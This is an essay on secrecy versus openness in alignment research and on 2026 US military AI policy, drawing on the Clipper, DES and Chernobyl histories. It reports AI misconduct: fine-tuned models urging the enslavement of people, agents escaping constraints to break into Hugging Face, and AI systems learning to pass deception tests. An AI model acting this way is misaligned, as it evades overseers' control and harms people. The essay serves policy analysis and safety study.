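Classified results are also harder to correct later. Anyone who notices an error in a published paper can point it out, even after ten years. If the paper is secret, someone whose discovery would overturn it may not know it exists.

Even researchers with no access to secrets can become more cautious about what they publish. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society, warning that some of its members' work on codes might break export rules. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that he had acted on his own and that the government had not harassed anyone. But the committee's staff also found that vague rules had created uncertainty that was bad for creative work.

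### How outsiders found emergent misalignment

A 2025 discovery shows what alignment research gains from openness. That February, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, most of them at universities and small non-profits, reported an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had fine-tuned the finished model, which means training it further, on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with a security hole and did not tell the user.

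The examples contained only code. But when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model about other subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave people, or gave advice that could have killed the user. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers, who called this "emergent misalignment", found it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits.

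The researchers then tested several explanations. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security lesson. This suggests that the implied bad intent mattered more than the code itself. The effect also appeared in open models, whose weights anyone can download. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

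By June, other researchers had produced the effect in open models several hundred times smaller than the largest, using bad medical or financial advice instead of code. The same month, OpenAI published a study of its own models that found a pattern of internal activity resembling a "toxic persona" and showed that a few hundred good examples could restore normal behaviour. In July, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* offered a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training.

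| What happened in 2025 | What made it possible | In a classified project |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders fine-tuned GPT-4o | OpenAI sold this service to the public | Only cleared staff could do it |
| They followed up a surprising result | They chose their own research topics | Insiders could, if their managers agreed |
| They published the results and data | They needed nobody's permission | Officials would have to approve |
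| Strangers repeated the work on open models | They could download the data and the models | They would not know what to repeat |
| OpenAI looked for the cause inside its models | It had read the outsiders' paper | Insiders could, if they knew of the effect |
| Others proposed a different cause | OpenAI had published its study | Only cleared readers could reply |

A classified project would therefore have prevented the first step. It would probably also have prevented publication, and so the replication and the public debate about the cause. Its staff might still have found the effect, since they would have had the same tools and more computing power. But OpenAI had employed alignment researchers for years and had not reported the effect before the outsiders did. OpenAI's study came four months after the outsiders' paper, and the average wait for a Top Secret clearance is about twice that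 long.

The loss would be smaller if capable open models still existed outside the secret project. Outsiders could have made the same discovery on Qwen, and the project's staff could have read about it. But no outsider could have checked whether the secret model had the same fault. This would matter most if the secret model was far more capable than any public one, because some faults might appear only in the more capable model.

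### The Clipper chip and its closed panel

On 16 April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting police with legal authority listen in. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept the design secret. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key in escrow. At the start of a call, the chip would send a Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained that call's key in a form that only the government could read.

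Few cryptographers trusted the secret SKIPJACK cipher, so the US government invited eleven outside experts to examine it. They would need security clearances and could publish their conclusions but not the details. Six declined, and the five who accepted first met on 21 June 1993 and published their findings on 28 July (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993, *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*).

The panel said that an evaluation on the scale of the NSA's own would have taken many years, so it mainly reviewed how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. It also ran its own tests on an NSA computer, with help from NSA staff. It found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, and judged that for 30 to 40 years nobody would break the cipher by trying every key. A Skipjack key was 24 bits longer than a key for the existing standard, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. If the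 cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years for an attack on Skipjack to cost as little as an attack on the existing standard did then.

The panel put off its verdict on the escrow system, parts of which were still being designed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the system. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA gave him a card with a related chip and agreed that he could publish whatever he learned. He did not know how Skipjack worked, so he sent data to the chip and recorded what it accepted.

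The access field was 128 bits long. It held a 32-bit serial number, an 80-bit encrypted copy of the call's key and a 16-bit checksum, a short code calculated from other data to reveal tampering. The receiving chip decrypted a call only if the checksum was right. It could not check the serial number or the encrypted key, because it did not have the sending chip's own key. A user could therefore try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,536 attempts because a 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values. The user could then encrypt calls with a strong cipher while sending a field that was useless to the police.

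The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replied for the government on 2 June 1994 in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. NIST pointed out that the flaw did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers, and quoted Blaze's own remark that a 28-minute delay was too long to set up a telephone call. It also stated that government researchers had recognised the weakness and accepted it.

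If the secret reviewers knew about the weakness, they had decided it was tolerable. The government was asking the public to adopt the system, but the public had no chance to disagree with that decision until Blaze published. The leaders of a secret AGI project might likewise honestly judge a known fault in a model acceptable, and nobody with a different view of the risk would hear about it.

Clipper is weaker evidence against closed panels than it first seems, because the panel had not yet reviewed the part that failed. The NSA also treated Blaze well. He thinks the scheme would probably have collapsed anyway, because it was expensive and few people trusted it.

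The NSA declassified the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998, and Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) posted their first notes, in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, the next day. Within about a week they could break a version missing three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, simple steps that combine two strings of bits. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) later described an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds that took about a quarter of the work of trying every key. The method did not extend to the full cipher, so the closed panel's main conclusion survived. But the public learned how narrow the security margin was only after the NSA released the design.

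Outsiders make mistakes too. Another group published attacks on shortened versions of Skipjack soon after its release, and in 2001 Louis Granboulan found that some of the attacks did not work. He could check them because both the attacks and the cipher were public.

### How secret knowledge strengthened a cipher

The earlier Data Encryption Standard (DES) better supports the case for secret expertise. IBM designed it in the 1970s for commercial and unclassified government data, and the NSA evaluated it. Anyone could read the full cipher, but IBM and the NSA withheld the reasons for parts of the design. The most puzzling parts were the S-boxes, eight tables that replace six bits with four and provide most of the cipher's strength. For years people suspected that the tables hid a trapdoor for the NSA.

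*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of the cipher's IBM designers, explained why the design had been kept secret. By 1974 the IBM team knew of an unpublished attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how each difference changes as it passes through the cipher. Combining the messages with the key leaves the difference unchanged, because the same key acts on both and cancels out. The attacker can therefore guess a likely pattern of differences without knowing the key, then use the pairs that fit the pattern to work out the key.

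The designers made such patterns unlikely. For any given difference between two inputs to an S-box, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs could produce the same difference in the output. A pattern's probability therefore fell to a quarter or less at each S-box it passed through. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack around 1990, it needed about 160 trillion chosen messages to break DES, far too many to be practical.

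Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the S-boxes. In a 2011 conference talk covered by Route Fifty, George said that the NSA had to change them to make them strong enough. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that IBM had designed the cipher and that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. Coppersmith describes them as his team's work. In each account, people with secret knowledge protected the public from an attack that no public reviewer would have known to test for.

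But the same secrecy left other people's ciphers vulnerable. In 1988 cryptographers began to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, with ideas related to differential cryptanalysis. FEAL's designers could not have read about the attack. According to Coppersmith, the method was kept secret partly because publishing it would have reduced the American lead in cryptography.

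The equivalent in an AGI race would be to discover that a common training method makes models deceptive, fix the problem at home and let the rival keep using the method. A country can benefit from a rival's weak cipher by reading the rival's messages, but it would gain much less from a rival's misaligned AGI, which might harm everyone. An official used to keeping codes secret could easily overlook this difference.

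DES also had a weakness that outsiders could see, its short key. The NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough, and the final key had 56 bits. At a workshop in 1976, one scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every possible key in a day. Most of the scientists the Senate committee's staff consulted thought the cipher would be adequate for at least five to ten years, and they were right. But the government kept DES as a standard for much longer, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

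The NSA's contribution to DES depended on a near-monopoly on cryptographic expertise. The agency has no comparable lead in alignment, where most experts work for companies and universities. It would have to hire them to gain one, and citizenship and clearance rules would exclude some of them. George himself said that the NSA "benefitted greatly" from the outside analysis that DES inspired.

### Rival laboratories and cleared reviewers

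Scientists can also reproduce much of ordinary peer review in secret. The historian Peter Westwick has described how researchers in the American national laboratories built a classified scientific community after the Second World War, with its own journals and conferences. A weapons designer could publish, win a reputation and face criticism from people who understood the subject, while only people with clearance could read the work.

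The United States set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its designers competed with those at Los Alamos and had good reason to look for faults in their rivals' work. In a 2015 review, the National Academies found that peer review at the weapons laboratories was healthy. They were more worried about competition between design teams, which had dwindled since the Cold War because the government had stopped ordering new weapons.

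The NSA examined Skipjack far more thoroughly than the outside panel did. Brickell and colleagues describe dozens of evaluators whose job was to break the cipher, many of whom worked on it for at least a year. The NSA also assigned less experienced people to attack it, because old habits would not limit what they tried.

These examples show that secret science can correct itself, but that it needs a second laboratory with its own staff, models and reputation to defend. A national AGI project would lack one if it merged everything into a single project. The government could keep two teams apart and pay each to examine the other's systems, but it would lose some of the speed that pooling their computing power was supposed to provide.

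Weapons designers could settle many arguments by exploding a bomb, at least until American nuclear testing ended in 1992, and cryptographers can show that a cipher is broken by decrypting a message. Alignment researchers have no comparable test, so they rely more on argument. Arguments benefit more than test results do from reviewers who think differently, which is less likely when the reviewers have passed the same vetting, work for the same employer and share its view of the rival.

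### The reactor defect at Chernobyl

Knowledge of a fault is useful only if it reaches the people who run the system. On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor's power surged instead of falling. The control rods were meant to stop the reaction by absorbing neutrons, but each had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a rod entered from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up for a few seconds. Nearly all the rods were withdrawn that night, which made the effect large enough to help destroy the reactor.

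In 1983, Soviet specialists testing a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, of the same type as Chernobyl's, saw that the shutdown button could make matters worse. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group found in 1992 that the chief designer had informed other plants and promised to change the design, but had not done so. The precautions he recommended never entered the operating instructions, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know about the danger.

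Secrecy is only part of the explanation. The designers seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings. But Soviet secrecy made that belief harder to challenge. Staff at one plant learned little about accidents at others, including a serious one at Leningrad in 1975 that pointed to weaknesses in the same reactor design. The Soviet government at first blamed the disaster mainly on the operators. The advisory group accepted this account in 1986 but changed its mind in 1992, after more information had come out.

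The developers of a secret AGI might know that it behaves badly in certain rare conditions and classify that fact because an enemy could exploit it. A military unit using the system without being told this would have no reason to avoid those conditions.

### What companies already withhold

Defenders of a state project reply that comparing it with open science is unfair, because AI companies are not open either. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training data, citing both competition and safety. Staff at AI companies sign confidentiality agreements, and outsiders cannot make a company release an embarrassing test result unless the law requires it.

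Trade secrecy also limits outside review, but it leaves more openings than classification does. Betley's team could study GPT-4o without its weights, using a service that OpenAI sold to anyone. Companies also sometimes let outsiders investigate and publish, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An employee who reveals a trade secret risks a lawsuit, while someone who reveals classified information can go to prison. If companies stopped offering their best models to the public, much of this difference would disappear.

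AT&T's response to Blaze shows that the publication of a flaw can depend on the researcher's employer. The company made the only full product based on the Clipper scheme, and some of its executives could not understand why its own researcher would publish a flaw in the scheme. The managers of Bell Laboratories defended him, arguing that a scientist's job was to tell the truth. A less independent laboratory might have stopped him from publishing, even without classification.

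The second reply is that publication can spread dangerous methods. A malicious person could also use the recipe for emergent misalignment to corrupt a model cheaply. Secrecy kept differential cryptanalysis out of the open literature for about fifteen years after IBM's team knew of it, which is a long time in AI. But a secret lasts only until someone else makes the same discovery, and AI has many more researchers than cryptography had in 1974. In the mathematical models, secrecy about a country's progress can also make a race less dangerous under some conditions.

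An AI system trained on text from the internet can learn from published papers how researchers test for deception, and so how to pass the tests. This gives alignment research a reason for secrecy that cryptography lacks, since a cipher cannot learn from papers about attacks on it. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing a method but keeping the exact questions private.

### Keeping capabilities secret and alignment public

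*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI safety, proposes a compromise in which states publish the code, training procedures and tests they use for alignment but keep secret whatever makes their models more powerful. If the United States published a better way of detecting deception, for example, its rivals would be less likely to lose control of their models, and the United States would keep its lead in capability.

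The argument assumes that people can separate the two kinds of research, though the post concedes that they form a spectrum. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, systems that monitor its behaviour and the results of deliberate attempts to make it misbehave lie near one end. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, lies further along. It makes models better behaved, but it also helped turn programs that only continued a text into useful assistants. For such mixed methods, the post suggests removing the details that would most help a rival and accepting a small loss where that fails.

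This is reasonable, but it undermines the post's stronger claim that alignment methods do not help anyone win a war or build a better product. A general would much rather have a system that reliably does what he intends. If unreliability keeps a rival from using its AI in battle, publishing a fix would help that rival. Publishing could still be worthwhile, because the same fix might prevent a catastrophe, but security officials would notice the help it gave the rival.

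Emergent misalignment would have been easy to publish under this scheme. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning and a small set of examples, and nobody could have built a stronger model from the paper. Publication would be harder if a fault appeared only in the secret model. Outsiders could not reproduce the fault, and the project might have to reveal how it had trained the model to describe the fault fully. Removing those details would protect the capability, but readers would have to take the result on trust, as they had to with Skipjack.

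IBM and the NSA published the DES cipher but hid the reasons for its design, because explaining how it resisted an attack would have revealed the attack. An AGI project that explained why its safeguards work could likewise reveal how to remove them. Outsiders could still examine DES much more fully than Skipjack, since anyone could attack the real cipher for as long as they liked.

Somebody would have to decide what counts as alignment. The post predicts that agencies would not publish voluntarily and calls for an independent authority, similar to NIST, that could require them to. NIST's predecessor turned to the NSA for help with DES because hardly anyone else in government understood the subject. In the 1990s, NIST chose the Skipjack reviewers and then defended the Clipper system against Blaze. An authority that borrowed its experts from the agency it regulated would tend to accept that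 agency's view of what was too dangerous to publish.

A project could also let outsiders test its system without showing them how it works. Classified testing under the June 2026 presidential memorandum could use cleared panels, but they would need more than the five weeks the Skipjack reviewers had, and permission to examine the whole system. Uncleared researchers could fine-tune a less capable version of the model on the project's own computers, so the weights would stay in the building. Blaze likewise had no clearance and found his flaw by testing a card, but the NSA had first agreed that he could publish the result.

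## What US security agencies have ordered and done on AI

American security agencies now have a record on AI itself, though almost all of it concerns systems that companies made. Most of the public record is orders and statements, which show what leaders want. There is much less evidence of what happened in practice, such as whether anyone tested a system properly or waived a check.

### The rules before 2026

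The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The latest publicly known version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. According to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, it is meant to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Most new weapons that could choose and attack targets on their own need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the secretary to give notice of such waivers.

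Michael Horowitz, who then led the Pentagon's policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters that the directive set requirements but did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive applies only to weapons, so the department could use AI to plan a campaign, or train an AGI, without a review under it.

In his much broader National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, President Biden sought to speed up agencies' adoption of AI, but he attached a framework that banned some uses, such as taking people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The framework also identified high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk, as EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) recounts. An agency's chief AI officer could waive those practices. Biden gave the voluntary testing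 of frontier models to a civilian institute within NIST, the government's standards agency. The tests were to cover whether a model could carry out malicious acts by itself, which is close to what worries alignment researchers.

### Hegseth's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officers and officials a six-page AI strategy for the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026). He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and started seven "pace-setting projects". One would build AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another would give the department's three million staff access to leading commercial models. Each project has a single leader, who reports progress every month and must have something for users to try within six months.

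Hegseth also set up the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The Board cannot waive the operational tests that major weapons programmes must pass before full production, because Congress requires them by law. But a commercial model that the Pentagon rents is not a major weapons programme, so that requirement does not cover it. Many of the Pentagon's other safety rules are not in statutes. One is Directive 3000.09, a departmental policy under which only the deputy secretary can waive a senior review. Hegseth did not explain how the Board's power fits with that rule.

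His instructions on testing are harder to interpret. He ordered officials to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation, among other things. Test and evaluation means the formal trials that establish whether a system works and is safe to use. Read literally, the order tells officials to remove whatever slows testing down. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself one of the obstacles. An official could therefore cite the order to justify either paying for faster testing or skipping a test.

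Under the strategy's most specific deadline, Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The panel of outside experts that examined the Skipjack cipher in 1993 had slightly longer, and it did not finish its work on the wider system. The companies will have run their own tests before release, but the Pentagon would have to find any fault specific to military use within the month, or after its staff had begun to rely on the model.

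Hegseth also ordered officials to track how quickly projects deploy their systems, how much people use them, how the systems affect missions and how "objective" a model's answers are. Officials must also rank the wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. None of these measures would show whether a system could be trusted to do what its users intended, and the word "safety" does not appear in the unclassified text. Officials tend to work towards what their superiors measure, which here is mostly speed and use. A classified annex might contain safeguards, but rules that three million people have to follow are unlikely to be kept there.

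### What "imperfect alignment" means

Hegseth wrote in the strategy that the department had to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If he meant alignment as AI researchers use the word, the head of the world's most powerful security agency has stated a policy of putting speed before alignment, as the critics predicted.

The surrounding text leaves this in doubt. The sentence appears in a paragraph about how fast the department learns and adopts new tools. Elsewhere in the strategy, Hegseth uses the verb "align" twice, once about staying consistent with the president's AI plan and once about making older guidance consistent with his own. In government, "alignment" often means agreement among all the offices concerned, which is slow to get. He may have meant only that a project should not wait for every office to sign off.

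However, some evidence supports the technical reading. The strategy is about AI, and the officials who drafted it deal with AI companies every week and would know the technical meaning. Disagreement between offices is also more often called a delay than a risk. He did not define the term, so choosing between the two readings is a matter of judgement. The bureaucratic reading seems slightly more likely because it matches his other uses of the word.

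If Hegseth meant "alignment" as agreement between offices, that would not be very reassuring, because projects would no longer wait for the agreement of offices that include the testers, the lawyers and the safety staff. Under either meaning, he told his subordinates to prefer speed to alignment when the two conflict, and to treat trade-offs about risk "as if we were at war".

The strategy is still an order about adopting models, which carries different risks from training an AGI. If a chatbot gives a logistics officer a wrong answer, the officer can correct it, and the department learns from the mistake. Hegseth relies on this when he writes of "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning". Trial and error is a sensible way to improve a drone, but losing control of an AGI might be irreversible. We don't know whether Hegseth would recognise that difference, since nothing in the strategy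 required him to consider it.

### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

Five months later President Trump signed a broader order with a different balance between speed and safety. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, replaced Biden's memorandum and applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Its four headings are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers" and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Under assurance, they must rigorously test every AI system they adopt and make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

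In the memorandum, Trump also ordered agencies to prioritize research on these four qualities, but he set no budget and made the work depend on money from Congress. He asked for a range where agencies can test AI for national security uses. The Pentagon, working through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels". White House officials would review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so outsiders may eventually see some of them. A classified annex was due within 90 days.

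Two provisions go beyond buying products. Agencies may develop AI themselves where commercial systems are inadequate, and officials must plan secure computing centres able to run "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". A national project would need such centres, though Trump did not order anyone to train a frontier model in them.

Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has a clear reason for this, since a supplier that disabled a system in the middle of a battle could get people killed. But if a supplier discovered after delivery that its model behaves deceptively in rare conditions, it could not withdraw or repair the model until officials agreed. Officials could still have the system switched off, but they probably know less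 about the model than its developer does.

### Whether the definitions cover unintended aims

The memorandum's definitions of the four qualities, paraphrased below, come from engineering. A system with unintended aims could appear to its testers to meet each one.

| Quality | Definition | How a system with unintended aims could appear to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It behaves well in the conditions that testers choose |
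| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including unplanned ones | It stays capable in new circumstances, whatever it is trying to achieve |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | Training changes its behaviour, but it learns a different objective that scores equally well |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it | Its outcomes look right, so nobody sees a reason to correct it |

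Steerability comes closest to alignment, because it concerns a system's objectives and what happens inside it. An official seeking to fund research on detecting hidden aims could reasonably cite it. But the definition covers whether people can shape a system, not how they would know they had succeeded. The memorandum contains nothing about systems that recognise a test, deceive their overseers or resist correction. Biden's tests for malicious behaviour came closer to addressing these problems, though they were voluntary and civilian.

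The definition of AI incident response has a similar gap. It covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, with technical malfunctions and enemy attacks as examples. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their performance had not degraded and no enemy had attacked them, but they were skilfully doing something difficult that nobody had authorised. An agency that applied the definition strictly might not recognise such an event as an incident involving its own AI system.

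The definitions set only a minimum, so the testing methods could fill these gaps. The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit those methods. If they have done so, the parts most relevant to deception may well be classified, which would at least keep those parts out of AI systems' training data.

### Four readings of the memorandum

Experts disagree about whether NSPM-11 is a step towards caution. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains two essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, who have both worked on these issues in government. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He thinks both presidents wanted human commanders to remain responsible for what AI does. But he also thinks a rule that depends on accountability works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks, and he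 questions whether this White House does.

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as an attempt to treat speed and safeguards "as joint requirements rather than a trade-off". He says the agencies depend on technology they did not build and cannot replace, so they are creating their own ways to check it. He takes the "controllable" standard to mean that people must be able to steer a system to the commander's intent and cut it off as soon as it goes wrong. This is a generous reading, but a former insider's expectations are some guide to how a careful official would apply the standard.

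In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Michael Klare (2026) contrasts the demand for rigorous testing with the administration's earlier hands-off approach. He attributes the change partly to evidence that AI models have got round their developers' restrictions. He also points to an executive order of 2 June, which lets the NSA decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered". The order sets up a voluntary review in which a security agency looks for flaws in these models before their public release.

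EPIC, a privacy group, says guardrails are disappearing. It points out that Biden's framework banned some uses of AI and set requirements for risky ones, while Trump's memorandum gives agencies a general duty to respect the law. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), published in *Small Wars Journal*, similarly describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

Klare and EPIC can both be right, because Klare compares the memorandum with Trump's own 2025 policy, while EPIC compares it with Biden's 2024 policy. They also worry about different dangers. EPIC focuses on civil liberties, and a framework that protected privacy perfectly could still have missed a model with hidden aims. On alignment, the memorandum improves on Hegseth's strategy by explicitly requiring control of AI systems. But Nguyen's idea of joint requirements does not settle what an agency should do when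 a test result is ambiguous and a rival is close. The agency cannot both deploy the system "without delay" and wait for a better test, and Trump did not say which duty comes first.

Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending in July, when Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for tighter definitions because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. No revised directive seems to have become public by early December. The delay may reflect neglect, disagreement or careful drafting. The 2023 requirements presumably still apply in the meantime, so the delay may have kept safety checks in place.

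### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest example of what happens when a supplier refuses its terms. In contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using its Claude models to run lethal autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of people in the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Hegseth's January strategy had already ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language and that models be free from a supplier's restrictions on lawful military use.

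On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes that let the department keep the company's products out of the department's own contracts and those of its contractors. Anthropic sued over both declarations, and the courts have reached different results under the two statutes, which are worded differently.

One statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic under that statute. The judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the declaration "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington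 upheld the declaration under that Act. The judges distinguished the California ruling and did not reject it (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). They also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy on AI safety.

The court's reasoning bears directly on alignment. The government had shown that Claude once declined to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared people would die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations, and that the court found this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*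 (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. Two of the three judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, while the third would have required malicious intent.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and training is also one of their main tools for alignment. Under this ruling, the department can treat the results of that training as a hazard even when the developer means no harm. A company that wants military business therefore has a reason to train its models to refuse less. Some refusals would be mistakes that get people killed, as the department argued, but others might be the only objection anyone raises to a terrible order.

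The Pentagon's position has a respectable basis, since few people would want a private company to decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. Nguyen thinks the dispute left open whether the laboratory, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress should decide, and he would choose Congress. Anthropic was not asking for more time to test a model or to slow its training. The case is therefore good evidence of how the Pentagon treats a contractor that objects, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat a warning about alignment.

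In the dispute, the department accepted a loss of capability to keep its authority over how it uses AI. Hegseth wanted the latest models within 30 days, yet he was ready to give up those of a leading developer. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing that technology. The department's choice suggests that keeping its authority is a third priority, which can outrank both speed and safety. An agency that cares this much about authority would hate for its AGI to have aims of its own. But it might also take the AGI's obedience in ordinary use as proof that it had none.

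In November the exclusion under the second statute was still in force, and Anthropic had challenged the appeals ruling. The California court had permanently blocked the other declaration, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Klare noted in September that many federal agencies were still using Claude. The courts have so far been a real but incomplete outside check, because they reviewed the department's legal powers, not the safety of any system, and the first final ruling came almost six months after the exclusion began.

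### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the promise "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), but it has no legal force. The Accord places no duties on the agencies that use the companies' models. It is little evidence of how a security agency would run its own project, except that it shows the president was content to leave safety to the developers' own controls.

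The Super Intelligence Force, announced five days later, has more to do with the agencies. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, though he helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice, according to Financial Express. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* also lists Emil Michael and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. Hegseth had told Michael's Pentagon office to set up the Barrier Removal Board, but the commission enforces consumer protection law, so not every member's job is to speed up AI.

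Clayton's remark that "the risk of not being first is high" is often quoted without what he said next, that being first "will better enable us to address those risks". Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, was making Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead improves safety. Like Aschenbrenner, he did not say what the country would do with the lead or when it would stop to use it. He was speaking to a newspaper the day before his appointment, and people in that position seldom say they would accept coming second.

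The Force's task is broader than the remark suggests. It must study risks as well as opportunities, and STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it will examine how the government learns of AI breaches and hacks. Its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. A useful sign would be whether it recommends letting anyone outside the chain of command delay a training run.

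### Who can stop or waive

The four signs of whether a project puts speed first are who can stop the work, who can waive a safety gate, how much goes to safety, and what happens to people who object. On the power to stop work, the public orders give responsibility to commanders and operators. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that responsibility for lawful use rests with them and "not within the software itself". No published order gives testers or engineers a general power to halt an AI system like the power Rickover's representatives had to halt work in a shipyard.

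The Pentagon also has smaller safeguards. In August, its chief information officer approved rules that treat code written by AI as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any change that AI makes to functions critical for safety or security. This is a sensible precaution against one way an AI system could do damage, and the department adopted it while its leaders were demanding speed. Its effect will depend on how much code each reviewer has to read.

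The power to stop also becomes more important as people do less. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Today a person begins an action, but the new text anticipates systems in which AI begins it and people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report. The doctrine says fast wars and enemy advances may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine concerns the future. But the doctrine justifies handing over more control by citing the adversary's speed, which is the reason critics expect.

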